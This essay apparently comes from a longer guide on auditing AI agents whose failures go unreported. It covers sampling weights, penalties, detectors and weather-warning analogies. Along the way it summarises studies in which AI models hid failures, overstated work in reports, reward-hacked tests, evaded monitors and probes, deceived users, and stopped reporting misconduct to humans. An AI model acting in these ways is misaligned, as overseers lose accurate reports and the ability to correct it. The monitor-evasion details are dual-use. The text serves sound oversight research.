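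Checking only the reported cases can be badly misleading. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Based on their text, about 95% of the postings it labelled remote were remote, so an auditor who checked only those would have approved the labels. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers listed as remote, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. These errors made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% smaller than it was.

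The auditors then check all 85 tasks against the written rule, without knowing which agent did each one. Farahat also had a person classify postings with the salary visible and with it hidden. The classifications followed pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible, though Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive.

Each audited task had a one in ten chance of being selected, so it counts as ten tasks. On average, the audit of A gives these results.

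| Kind of failure | Reported | Found in 85 audits | Estimated unreported | Estimated total | Reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 120 | 3 | 30 | 150 | 0.8 |
| Silent | 30 | 12 | 120 | 150 | 0.2 |
| Both | 150 | 15 | 150 | 300 | 0.5 |

Estimates from a single audit will differ from these averages by chance. The estimated total would typically be off by about 33 failures, and the estimated reporting probability for silent failures could easily fall anywhere between 0.14 and 0.33.

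The last step is to correct the reward. So far a task has earned 1 if nobody reported a failure and 0 if somebody did, which gave silent failures an average of 0.8. The team can instead divide the loss from a report by the reporting probability for that kind of failure. A reported crash then loses 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a reported silent failure loses 1/0.2 = 5, so their rewards are −0.25 and −4. Unreported failures still earn 1, so both kinds of failure now average 0. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the reporting probabilities. If the true probability for silent failures is 0.14 rather than 0.2, they still earn 0.3 on average.

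### How many audits a team needs

A small number of audits can detect a common problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce, and calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only one case in a hundred fails, reaching the same probability takes 459 audits.

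Comparing two agents takes far more. To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, the number of audits per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For agent A's 30% and agent B's 35%, this is about 1,370, more than the 1,000 tasks each agent has done. For 30% and 40%, it would be about 350.

User reports can reduce the number of audits needed. If each agent has a long record and user reports of failure are never false, the team already knows the share of tasks with reported failures and can audit only the other tasks. The number of audits needed to tell A from B then falls to about 900 per agent.

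An automated judge can help too, depending on how the team uses it. Take the code checker from the earlier example, which warns about 90% of A's visible failures, 30% of its silent ones and 10% of its successes. It therefore passes 90% of successes and 40% of failures, or 75% of all tasks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the standard correction for such a judge:

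true success rate = (share passed − pass rate for failures) / (pass rate for successes − pass rate for failures)

For A, this is (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.70, which is right. But people have to measure the two pass rates by checking tasks, and dividing by 0.5 magnifies any errors in those rates. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, using this checker would take about 2.4 times as many human checks as a plain random audit of the same precision. They tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Only six needed fewer human labels than direct auditing, and no pairing did on a test with images.

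The same checker is more useful for sorting tasks before the audit. If the team audits the same percentage of tasks with a warning as without one, and weights the two failure rates by group size, it needs about 28% fewer audits than without sorting. The checker doesn't have to be accurate, because both rates come from human checks. Choi and colleagues sorted a model's answers by its stated confidence, which was often too high, and estimated its accuracy from 200 human labels. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, while an unsorted sample would give about 2.8. Sampling the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to tiny groups.

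### Audits that a low score triggers

Many teams audit the cases that an automated checker flags as doubtful. Suppose a team audits every flagged task and no others. For agent A, it audits 250 tasks and finds 180 failures. For agent B, whose 350 failures are all silent, it audits 170 tasks and finds 105. B looks better whether the team divides the failures it found by all tasks (18% for A against 10.5% for B) or by audited tasks (72% against 62%). Running a million tasks would give the same percentages, because the audits would still miss the silent failures that the checker passes.

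*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about a team that wants to find the best of several systems, has a cheap score for every case and can pay for expert checks of some. If the team uses only the scores, there are always two situations that produce identical scores but have different best systems, and in at least one of them the team will choose wrongly at least half the time. If the team uses the scores to choose which cases to check, then treats the checked cases as typical, its estimate can converge to a wrong value no matter how many cases it checks.

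A correction for a judge's errors on one system can't be safely reused on another, because the errors can differ between systems. The checker passes 83% of B's tasks. With the pass rates measured on A, the formula above gives B a failure rate of 14% instead of 35%.

The team can fix this by giving every case some chance of a check and recording that chance. It can then use the doubly robust formula from earlier, with the routine score as the prediction. For each checked case, it subtracts the score from the true value, divides the difference by the chance of a check, and adds the result to the score. The chance may depend on the score, as long as it is never zero. In the example, the team could keep auditing every task with a warning and add a random tenth of the rest. It would find about 12 more failures for A and 24 or 25 for B. Counting each of these as ten brings the totals to the correct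 300 and 350.

Ao and colleagues also worked out where checks are most useful. The best probability of checking a task is proportional to the square root of the average squared gap between the judge's score and the truth on tasks of that kind. If a judge's yes-or-no verdicts are wrong on 4% of one kind of task and 36% of another, the team should check the second kind three times as often. In simulations, this rule cut total costs by about half compared with checking all tasks at the same rate. In a test on classifying customer-support tickets, their method picked the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. The method also adjusts its margins of error for repeated looks at the data, so a team can stop as soon as one system is clearly ahead.

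As with any weighting, a very low chance makes the estimate unstable. In Farahat's audit, a single reading could stand for 300 postings.

### Training on cheap and costly labels together

If a team also trains a reward model on the audited tasks, it has to decide how many cheap labels to add. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks. They trained a model first on cheap labels from a much smaller model, then on correct labels that cost ten times as much. The table gives the best mix they found for each of four budgets, measured in the price of one correct label.

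| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With the second budget, nine labels in ten were cheap, but about half the money went to costly ones. The model quickly learned what the task was from the cheap labels, and after that one costly label improved it more than ten additional cheap ones.

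User reports are a worse source of easily obtained labels than the small model was. The small model made mistakes, but there was no particular reason to expect them to be concentrated in one kind of case, whereas reviewers label most silent failures as successes. Training a reward model on more reports would reinforce that error, and the audited examples would have to correct it. A team with few audits should therefore make sure they include silent failures.

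Later work has focused on evaluation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a small set of costly labels to calibrate cheap scores. It derives a rule that the share of the budget spent on costly labels should equal the share of the estimate's variance that comes from the calibration. With costly labels for 5% of cases, the method ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every case this way. By the paper's rule, spending a larger share of the budget on costly labels would have given a more precise result for the same money.

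### What a hidden failure has to cost

Audits change the agent's incentives as well as the team's estimates. Suppose a failure that nobody notices earns 1, a failure that the agent admits earns 0, and the team audits 10% of tasks. If the auditors find a hidden failure, the agent loses L. Hiding a failure then earns

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

on average, which is below 0 only if L is greater than 9.

The doubly robust formula gives the same number. A hidden failure has a score of 1 and a true value of 0, so the corrected reward is 1 if nobody audits the task and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9 if somebody does. Weighting rewards by audit probability therefore makes hiding a failure earn the same reward on average as admitting it, and any larger penalty makes admitting it earn more.

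The penalty has to grow quickly as audits become rarer or less thorough.

| Tasks audited | Penalty must exceed, if auditors find every hidden failure | If they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 |

Large, rare penalties also make training noisy. If the training program compares eight attempts at a task and audits each with probability 0.1, in 43% of cases it will audit none of the eight and reward every hidden failure among them. The agent must not be able to predict which tasks the team will audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a system that assigns audits at random for this reason, and notes that predictable audits are equivalent to no audits for an agent that is gaming them.

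A team can lower the necessary penalty by rewarding the agent for admitting failure. If an admitted failure earns 0.5, the penalty only has to exceed 4. But success then earns only 0.5 more than an admitted failure, so the agent has less reason to do the work.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured what happens when the reward for honesty is too low or too high. They trained models to say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. "Buggy" earned r if the model supplied an input on which the function failed, and "correct" earned b without any check. If p is the model's initial chance of finding such an input, reporting a bug should earn more than calling the buggy function correct when p × r is greater than b. In every run above that threshold, the models went on reporting bugs. Most runs well below it ended with models that called nearly every buggy function correct.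 Two models also called about half of the correct functions buggy when p × r was three times b, but not when it was twice b.

### Random review of answers that nobody flagged

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a training protocol that combines screening with random audits. A model either answers a question or declines. A second model screens the answer and may flag it as wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, such as a person or a procedure that takes more resources than the screening. Each unflagged answer goes to the judge with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model is given its result.

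Every answer therefore has at least a ρ chance of reaching the judge, whatever the screening model does. A screening model that never flags anything cannot hide errors permanently, and the protocol can penalise both models when the judge finds an error that the screening model passed. Agarwal and colleagues add that developers should not record an unjudged answer as correct, which is an easy mistake to make with a bug tracker. To estimate overall quality, they give a weight of 1/ρ to each judged answer that the screening model had passed.

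The guarantee covers exposure, and exposure may not be enough to deter errors. A wrong answer has to cost more on average than the agent gains from it. If we ignore accidental errors, the condition is

penalty × (chance that the judge condemns a wrong answer − chance that the judge condemns a right one) > gain

Here, the penalty is the difference between the rewards for a passed and a condemned answer. Suppose the code checker does the screening, ρ is 0.1, and the judge condemns 90% of the wrong answers it sees and 5% of the right ones. A silent failure reaches the judge with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and a success with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The judge is therefore about 32 percentage points more likely to condemn a silent failure than a success, so the penalty must be more than 3.1 times the gain. If the screening model stops flagging answers, the penalty must be nearly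 12 times the gain. A cautious team would set the penalty for the second case, because training can change the screening model too (see "When the system being graded can change what gets reported").

Agarwal and colleagues have not tested this protocol. In their experiments, test suites checked whether the code was correct, and a separate program adjusted the rewards of the coding model and its screening model during training. The share of attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while the best of the main alternatives ended at 60%. On a different benchmark, the model again submitted fewer wrong programs, but it also declined many more tasks and solved fewer. Each result comes from a single training run. When they trained a coding model alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost every task.

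### False claims in ordinary work reports

Comparing an agent's report with its log takes much less work than auditing outcomes. Smyth and colleagues did this with tasks designed for OverclaimBench. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied everyday work, using logged conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of the 435 work reports they sampled, and two or more in 100 of them.

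Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misread a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or stated a guess about the cause of a bug as fact. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the user's pull request had not changed. An evaluator who checked only the tests would have accepted the report.

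Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a challenged claim. This collection depends on users noticing the problem, so it probably overrepresents obvious ones. The 37% figure doesn't have this bias, because the researchers checked the sampled reports whether or not anyone had complained.

They also built FaithDetector by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of the common patterns and having it compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a one-sentence request instead, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers labelled the claims themselves and warn that they may have made some of the same errors as the detector. They also left out claims they could not settle from the logs, so we can learn little from these figures about failures that leave no trace.

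### Separate scores for the work and the report

Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators score the task and the report separately. To test such a scheme, an evaluator would write overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports on the same work. Only the report score should differ among the three.

One of their cases shows why the over-hedged version matters. An agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them, a chart button, it had added only an import that the tooltip needed. The table gives two scores for the overstated report and three alternatives. The first score subtracts 1 for each false claim. The second, one possible remedy, gives 0.5 for stating the finished work and 0.5 for stating what is unfinished, then subtracts 1 for each false claim.

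| Report | Penalty for false claims only | Credit for disclosure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: all seven places have the tooltip | −1 | −0.5 |
| Faithful: six have it, the button does not | 0 | 1 |
| Selective: lists the six, leaves out the button | 0 | 0.5 |
| Over-hedged: some changes made, please check | 0 | 0 |

If the score penalises only false claims, the last three reports tie, although only one states what remains to be done. With an imperfect detector, the vague report scores highest on average. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims, so a faithful report with seven claims would lose 0.16 on average, while one that claims nothing would lose nothing. Training on that score would teach an agent to leave things out. The second score requires a list of what the report should mention, which the evaluator should write from the log before reading the report.

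Separate scores also avoid the drawback of rewarding admissions. A faithful report earns the same credit whether the task succeeded or failed, so success is still worth a full point more than an admitted failure. Whoever scores the task must not see the report, or confident wording may raise both scores. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its output, and its judge gave it higher scores even though it had not become more accurate. They have not yet trained an agent with separate scores, and they warn that such an agent might learn to evade the detector.

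A report score cannot replace outcome audits, because a report can be faithful to the log even if the program returns a wrong total.

### When auditors miss failures too

Auditors can still miss failures in a randomly selected sample of tasks. Suppose they recognise only 80% of the silent failures they examine. The audit of A would then put the total at about 276 instead of 300, and the reporting probability for silent failures at 0.24 instead of 0.2. The weighting cannot correct this because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out for their own estimator, it recovers the average of the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the truth.

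The standard that auditors compare against can also be wrong. Farahat first treated the employers' own "remote" field as correct, which made some of the model's labels look like false alarms. Farahat then read those postings and found that 86% of them did describe remote jobs, so the field was wrong for those.

A team can measure what share of failures its auditors find by secretly adding tasks with planted failures. If the auditors find 16 of 20 planted silent failures, the team can estimate the total number of real ones by dividing the number found by 0.8. This assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones, and 20 are too few for a precise rate. The estimate also excludes failures that no auditor could recognise.

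The team also has to choose between auditing more tasks and auditing each one more thoroughly. In the example, failures that the auditors miss lower the estimate by 24, however many tasks they check. With 85 audits, chance typically shifts the estimate by more than 24, so auditing more tasks is worthwhile. With 340 audits, chance shifts it by only about 13, and the team would gain more from a second, deeper check of the tasks it has already drawn.

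## When the system being graded can change what gets reported

The main limit of the comparison with storm records is that a trained policy adapts to how it is reported. Training changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises the reward, and the reward depends on reports. People may get better or worse at reporting tornadoes, but the storms do not change in response to being counted.

Suppose agent B continues training and its silent failures become subtler, so that reviewers notice them with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. B still fails 350 of 1,000 tasks, but reviewers now report only 35 of the failures. A team that still assumes 0.2 will count each report as five failures and estimate a total of 175. B's estimated failure rate is then 17.5%, half the true rate and well below agent A's 30%. The correction showed that A was the better agent when it used the right probabilities, but the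 outdated one makes B look better again.

### Why the probability has to come from the current policy

A reporting probability is an average over the failures that a particular policy produces. Suppose half of B's silent failures are large errors, which reviewers notice with probability 0.3, and half are small errors, which they notice with probability 0.1. The average is 0.2. If training replaces the large errors with small ones, the average falls to 0.1, even though reviewers are just as attentive.

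Let F be the number of failures of one kind, p_new the average chance that reviewers notice the current policy's failures, and p_old the value that the team uses in its correction. Reviewers report F × p_new failures on average, and the team divides this by p_old:

estimated failures = F × p_new / p_old

The estimate is right only if p_new equals p_old, so the team has to measure the reporting probability on the current policy's own output.

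An outdated reporting probability also gives the agent a reason to hide its failures better. The corrected reward from the audit example subtracts 1/0.2 = 5 for each reported silent failure, so a silent failure earns 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 on average. If reviewers notice only a tenth of silent failures, the average rises to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Under the uncorrected reward, the same change would raise it only from 0.8 to 0.9. The correction therefore removes the reward for failing silently but makes the gain from becoming harder to catch five times as large. If the team updates the probability to 0.1, the average returns to 0, but the penalty for each report doubles to 10, so halving the reporting probability again would gain the agent another 0.5.

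### When to measure it again

The team cannot use a fall in reports to decide when to update the probability, because the fall could also mean that B fails less often. A better method is to audit a random sample of the tasks with no report and compare the number of failures found with the number the correction predicts.

With 35 reports and an assumed probability of 0.2, the correction predicts 140 unreported failures among the other 965 tasks, or 15%. The actual number is 315, or 33%. If the team audits 50 of these tasks and treats 12 or more failures as a warning, it will detect the fall in probability 93% of the time. If the probability hasn't changed, the team will get a false warning about 5% of the time. A smaller fall, from 0.2 to 0.15, would take about 220 audits to detect as reliably.

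An automated monitor's score is no substitute for these audits. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on programming problems. The model had access to one test for each problem and could cheat by writing code that returned the answer to that test. Honest solutions usually require some reasoning, so two of the study's monitors penalised the model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning.

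In all six runs with these monitors, the median suspicion score at the end of training was zero. The share of attempts that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one was 9%, 13% and 16% in three of the runs and 88%, 93% and 94% in the other three. The cheating models had learned to begin with generic planning text, which delayed the answer until after the point that the monitor checked. The results show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often such monitors fail, because the researchers ran only three repetitions per monitor, in a setting where earlier work had found cheating common.

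The change can also be quick. In the three runs that ended in near-total cheating, it took hold at steps 40, 54 and 96 of 120. Auditing only at the start and end of training would therefore leave most of it uncorrected. A team could instead audit a few tasks from every step and estimate the probability from the most recent audits. If each step uses 256 attempts, auditing 5% of them gives about 50 audits every four steps. Including audits from more steps makes the estimate more precise, but more of those audits describe earlier versions of the policy. The team should also start a new estimate whenever it changes the reviewers, their instructions or what they can see.

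### How missing reports distort warning scores

Storms cannot respond to the record, but forecasters can, because the record determines how well their warnings score. The US National Weather Service counts a severe thunderstorm warning as correct if it receives a report of large hail, a gust of at least 58 mph (50 knots), wind damage or a tornado. According to Ramsey, Ortega and Lakshmanan (2011), in *A technique for spatial evaluation of severe thunderstorm warnings*, one such report within the warning's area and period is enough. The service uses two main scores:

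probability of detection = recorded events with a warning / all recorded events

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no recorded event / all warnings

*Impacts of Distance from the Nearest Radar, Time of Day, Resident Population* (Maldonado-Jaime, Ferguson and Schumacher, 2020) reports national figures of about 0.78 and 0.49 for severe thunderstorm warnings.

Unreported events affect the two scores differently. Suppose 100 tornadoes strike a region and forecasters issue 140 warnings, 70 of which correctly predict one tornado each.

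| Tornadoes that people report | Probability of detection | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70/100 = 0.70 | 70/140 = 0.50 |
| Half | 35/50 = 0.70 | 105/140 = 0.75 |
| 60% of those with a warning, 30% of the others | 42/51 = 0.82 | 98/140 = 0.70 |

If people report half of the tornadoes whether or not there was a warning, the detection score doesn't change, because hits and misses disappear from the record in equal proportion. But half of the correct warnings count as false alarms. If a warning makes people more likely to look for a tornado and report it, the detection score becomes too high.

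Scores from the forecast office near Atlanta resemble the second row. *A Comparison of Severe Thunderstorm Warning Verification Statistics and Population Density* (Dobur) covers more than 6,000 severe thunderstorm warnings for 96 counties from 1995 to 2002. The counts in the table are averages per county, adjusted for area.

| People per square mile | Warnings | Recorded events | Probability of detection | False-alarm ratio |
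|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,229 | 117 | 93 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 252 | 84 | 62 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 84 | 63 | 38 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 41 | 55 | 26 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 52 | 19 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the most crowded counties, 55% of warnings were followed by a recorded event, compared with 30% in the emptiest. If the warnings were equally good everywhere, warned storms in the emptiest counties were a little over half as likely to produce a qualifying report as those in the most crowded ones. Forecasters might also have issued too many warnings for the countryside. Dobur thinks missing reports explain at least part of the difference, because the crowded counties received more warnings and still had a lower false-alarm ratio.

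Not all regions show this pattern. In *Nonmeteorological Factors in Warning Verification*, Davis and LaDue studied five forecast offices from 1998 to 2001. Crowded counties had more recorded events, but neither score had a consistent relationship with population. In *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues examined the 2,010 tornado warnings of 2018 and again found a lower false-alarm ratio where more people lived. They could not calculate how often the storms in each group of areas produced tornadoes, so some of the difference may be meteorological.

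Both studies that found a relationship suggest that forecasters may respond to it. Dobur writes that forecasters may learn from experience to expect reports of marginal storms from crowded counties, and so become readier to issue warnings there. Holiday and colleagues suggest that forecasters may worry less about false alarms over farmland, where a warning disturbs fewer people. Neither study tested these explanations, and Dobur notes that forecasters do not consciously issue more warnings for crowded counties.

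### Wind reports at the warning threshold

The record of thunderstorm winds makes the scores easier to influence, because most of its wind speeds are estimates. Tirone, Gallus and colleagues (2020) report in *A Machine Learning Tool to Provide Probabilities That Thunderstorm Wind Damage Reports* that 89.1% of the 186,181 wind damage reports from 2007 to 2018 were estimates. Many of these came from damaged trees. Tirone and colleagues say that such reports often receive a speed of at least 50 knots because that is enough to verify a warning. But an old or diseased tree can fall in a weaker wind.

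Wind estimates cluster at the 50-knot threshold. *Reliability and Climatological Impacts of Convective Wind Estimations* (Edwards, Allen and Carbin, 2018) counted 54,229 estimates of 50 knots from 2006 to 2015 and only 366 of 51 knots. Nothing in the atmosphere could cause such a drop. *A machine learning approach to mitigate problems with estimated winds* (Gallus, Tirone and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of estimates were exactly 50 knots, compared with 13% of measurements.

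They also trained a model on about 20,000 measured reports to predict, from the place and time, the written description and weather conditions near the storm, whether a report reflects a wind of at least 50 knots. It gave reports of estimated 50-knot gusts an average probability of 57%, and reports of measured ones 81%. The gap between the two figures is better evidence that many of the estimates are too high than the 57% alone. The 57% can't be read as the share of estimates that were really severe, because the model also scored measured reports too low. A measured 50-knot gust is severe by definition, so their 81% should have been 100%.

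Readings from nearby instruments also suggest that spotters overestimate wind speeds. Lincoln (2024), in *A Comparison of Spotter-Estimated Winds to Observed Winds in the Midwest*, compared 88 estimates with readings from weather stations within half a mile. Most estimates were higher than the strongest gust the station recorded within 15 minutes, and more than half were too high by at least 10 mph. The result was similar for 7,176 estimates made within five miles of a station.

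These studies found that reported wind speeds cluster at the threshold and tend to be too high, but did not establish why. Edwards and colleagues infer that the wish to verify warnings strongly influences the record, but say the extent is "not knowable numerically without explicit documentation". Some of the pattern may have innocent explanations. In a wind-tunnel experiment they cite, volunteers with no warning to verify judged a 60 mph wind to be 75 mph on average. The threshold is also a round number, 50 knots, and observers favour round numbers at other speeds too. Official policy requires a wind speed even for a report that describes only damage, so an employee who knows only that a tree fell may enter the lowest severe value by default.

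Comparing entries for similar tree damage inside and outside warnings could test for the motive. An entry of 50 knots improves the scores if a warning was in effect, but otherwise counts as a missed event. If entries cluster at 50 knots more inside warnings than outside them, after accounting for the strength of the storms, that would suggest that the scores affect the entries. Similarly, if the people responsible for an AI agent also decide which complaints count as bugs, a developer can check whether they classify the same complaint differently when they don't know which agent it concerns.

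### Optimising against a fixed detector

Motive matters less with a trained policy. Agent A learned to hide its crashes by trial and error, without any intention to mislead, and a policy optimised against a fixed detector can learn to evade it in the same way.

Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They penalised the model whenever a monitor detected this. The monitor was either a much larger language model that read the code or a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With either monitor, most of the ten training runs still ended with the model cheating.

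The model learned to make its cheating look harmless. Without a monitor, 5% of cheating answers had a block of explanation after the code, and 5% printed labelled test results. With the language-model monitor, those shares were 29% and 21%. The monitor was slightly less accurate on answers with these features. When the researchers used the probe, the model first cheated in ways that the probe already missed. Later, the model's internal activity also changed so that the probe gave its cheating lower scores.

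Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones whose verdicts were correct except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial monitors did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. When a monitor misses cheating at random, every form of cheating is equally likely to be caught, so the agent gains nothing by switching from one form to another. With the 10% error rate, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. High accuracy before training is weak evidence that a monitor will work well during training if its errors follow a pattern the agent can learn.

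Some monitors worked. A probe trained on examples of the same kind of cheating suppressed it, although the model's internal activity still shifted to evade the probe when the training data came in a new order. More frequent or heavier penalties reduced cheating further but made evasion more likely, because the monitor then dominated the reward. The researchers used what they learned from the programming task to design better monitors for medical advice and biographies, some of which kept bad behaviour at the level it had before training. All the experiments used one small model that did not write out its reasoning.

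A detector can get worse even if the reward never uses it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment on probes for deception in four models. After reinforcement learning that did not penalise the models for what the probes found, the probes' average AUC on unfamiliar kinds of data was 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A team therefore has to re-estimate detection rates after any substantial training.

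### Training the monitor alongside the agent

A method published in November 2026 trains the monitor as well, so that it can learn to recognise new forms of deception. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe a game between an agent and a monitor, with a fixed verifier as referee. The agent does a task and receives a reward based on the part of its work that an evaluator sees. The monitor then reads the full transcript and either reports no deception or describes what the agent did, quotes the evidence and explains why it was deceptive. The verifier checks this and gives the monitor a score V:

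- +c if the monitor correctly exposes deception
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none
- −c otherwise, for example if it invents evidence or misses deception

The agent's payoff is its observed reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments, the penalty is zero when V is negative, so the agent gains nothing from a false accusation. The monitor learns faster than the agent so that it can catch up with each new trick.

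Li and colleagues prove that the two players in a finite version of this game can reach an equilibrium, where the monitor chooses the best response to every transcript and the agent chooses the best policy given that monitor. If the verifier makes no mistakes and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent can gain from misleading the evaluator, the monitor would expose any deception and the agent does not deceive. That gain is the gap between observed and true return from Theorem 4.5, compared with the same gap for an honest, optimal policy, which the proof assumes exists.

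If the verifier makes mistakes, the result still holds as long as its average error on every possible input is less than c/2 and the penalty is large enough to allow for those errors. Without these errors, a correct response from the monitor scores at least c more than an incorrect one. If the verifier can score the correct response too low and the incorrect one too high, each by ε, the difference can shrink to c − 2ε, which is above zero only if ε is less than c/2. Otherwise, the monitor may earn more by giving the wrong answer.

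The researchers tested the method in three settings. In a role-play, a user asks an agent about a mistake or a hidden goal. In a search task, the agent can use a forbidden tool that reveals the answers. In an online shop, it can use two restricted tools as shortcuts. They first trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, then tried to remove the resulting deception. The table shows the results for their largest agent, with 8 billion parameters.

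| Training | Deception in role-play | Searches that used the forbidden tool | Searches solved without it | Purchases completed without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Monitor that writes critiques, not trained | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor trained alongside the agent | 7.2% | 0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
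| The same, with a 3-billion-parameter monitor | 5.6% | 0% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

With the fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Some agents learned to admit a mistake but present a deliberate act as an accident, or to invent a respectable reason for recommending a product that earned them a secret commission. Training the monitor largely prevented this. Deception in the role-play averaged 26 percentage points lower across the study's three agents than with the best alternative for each agent. This average is less certain than the results for the forbidden tools. The reported margin on the 7.2% is about 18 points, and for one of the smaller agents the margins of the method and the best alternative overlap.

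The measured verifier errors do not establish that the theorem's condition holds. In the search task, the verifier wrongly rejected between 9% and 24% of valid accusations, depending on the model used as the verifier. A wrong rejection changes the score from +c to −c, so these rates correspond to average errors between 0.18c and 0.49c, all below the limit of c/2. But the theorem requires an error below c/2 on every possible input, and the average can be below that limit even if the verifier nearly always misjudges some type of transcript. Because the verifier stays fixed, an agent that found such transcripts could exploit them however well the monitor learned.

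When the researchers removed a simple check that quoted evidence appears in the transcript, the verifier approved about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time.

The agents and monitors all had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, except for one monitor with 3 billion. That monitor's success is encouraging for teams that need to supervise a model more capable than their monitor, but the verifier in that test had 8 billion parameters, as many as the agent. The experiments do not show whether a small verifier would withstand a much more capable agent. The method also depends on the transcript containing evidence of the deception. It is easy to see in a transcript that an agent used a forbidden tool, but there may be no clear sign that a program it wrote returns a wrong total.

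### Agents that stopped telling humans

Some developers use groups of agents and may rely on them to report one another's misconduct. The probability that they do so can also fall during training, even if the reward never penalises a report. In *Avalon-M1* (November 2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. They communicate through a message board, and training reinforces all of them according to the group's total reward.

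The researchers tested ten checkpoints, from step 50 to step 200, in three simulated situations, running each situation 30 times per checkpoint. In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. In the third, they played engineers who had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report.

| Situation | Who reported | Step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
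|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a complaint to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the human evaluation team | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Doctored report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |

The agents did not become more willing to do harm. They never took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every checkpoint. They also continued to recognise the problem. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of the cyberattack runs, although this fell to 70% by step 200. In the doctored-report case, reporting returned to 68% at step 190 before falling again, and the difference in reporting between the first and last checkpoints is not statistically significant.

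Because every run contained a problem to report, these shares directly measure the probability of reporting. At step 50, a team could have divided the 23 reports from 30 cyberattack runs by 0.77 and recovered the right total. At step 200, there were no reports to scale up, so only a check that did not depend on the agents would have found the attacks.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. Their experiments do not isolate this cause. They did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the shared reward may not be responsible. From step 186 onwards, they also used a different model to play the other agents in the cyberattack, but this cannot explain the main decline because reporting had already fallen to 3% or less by step 150. They plan to test whether rewarding reports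 to humans during training prevents the decline.
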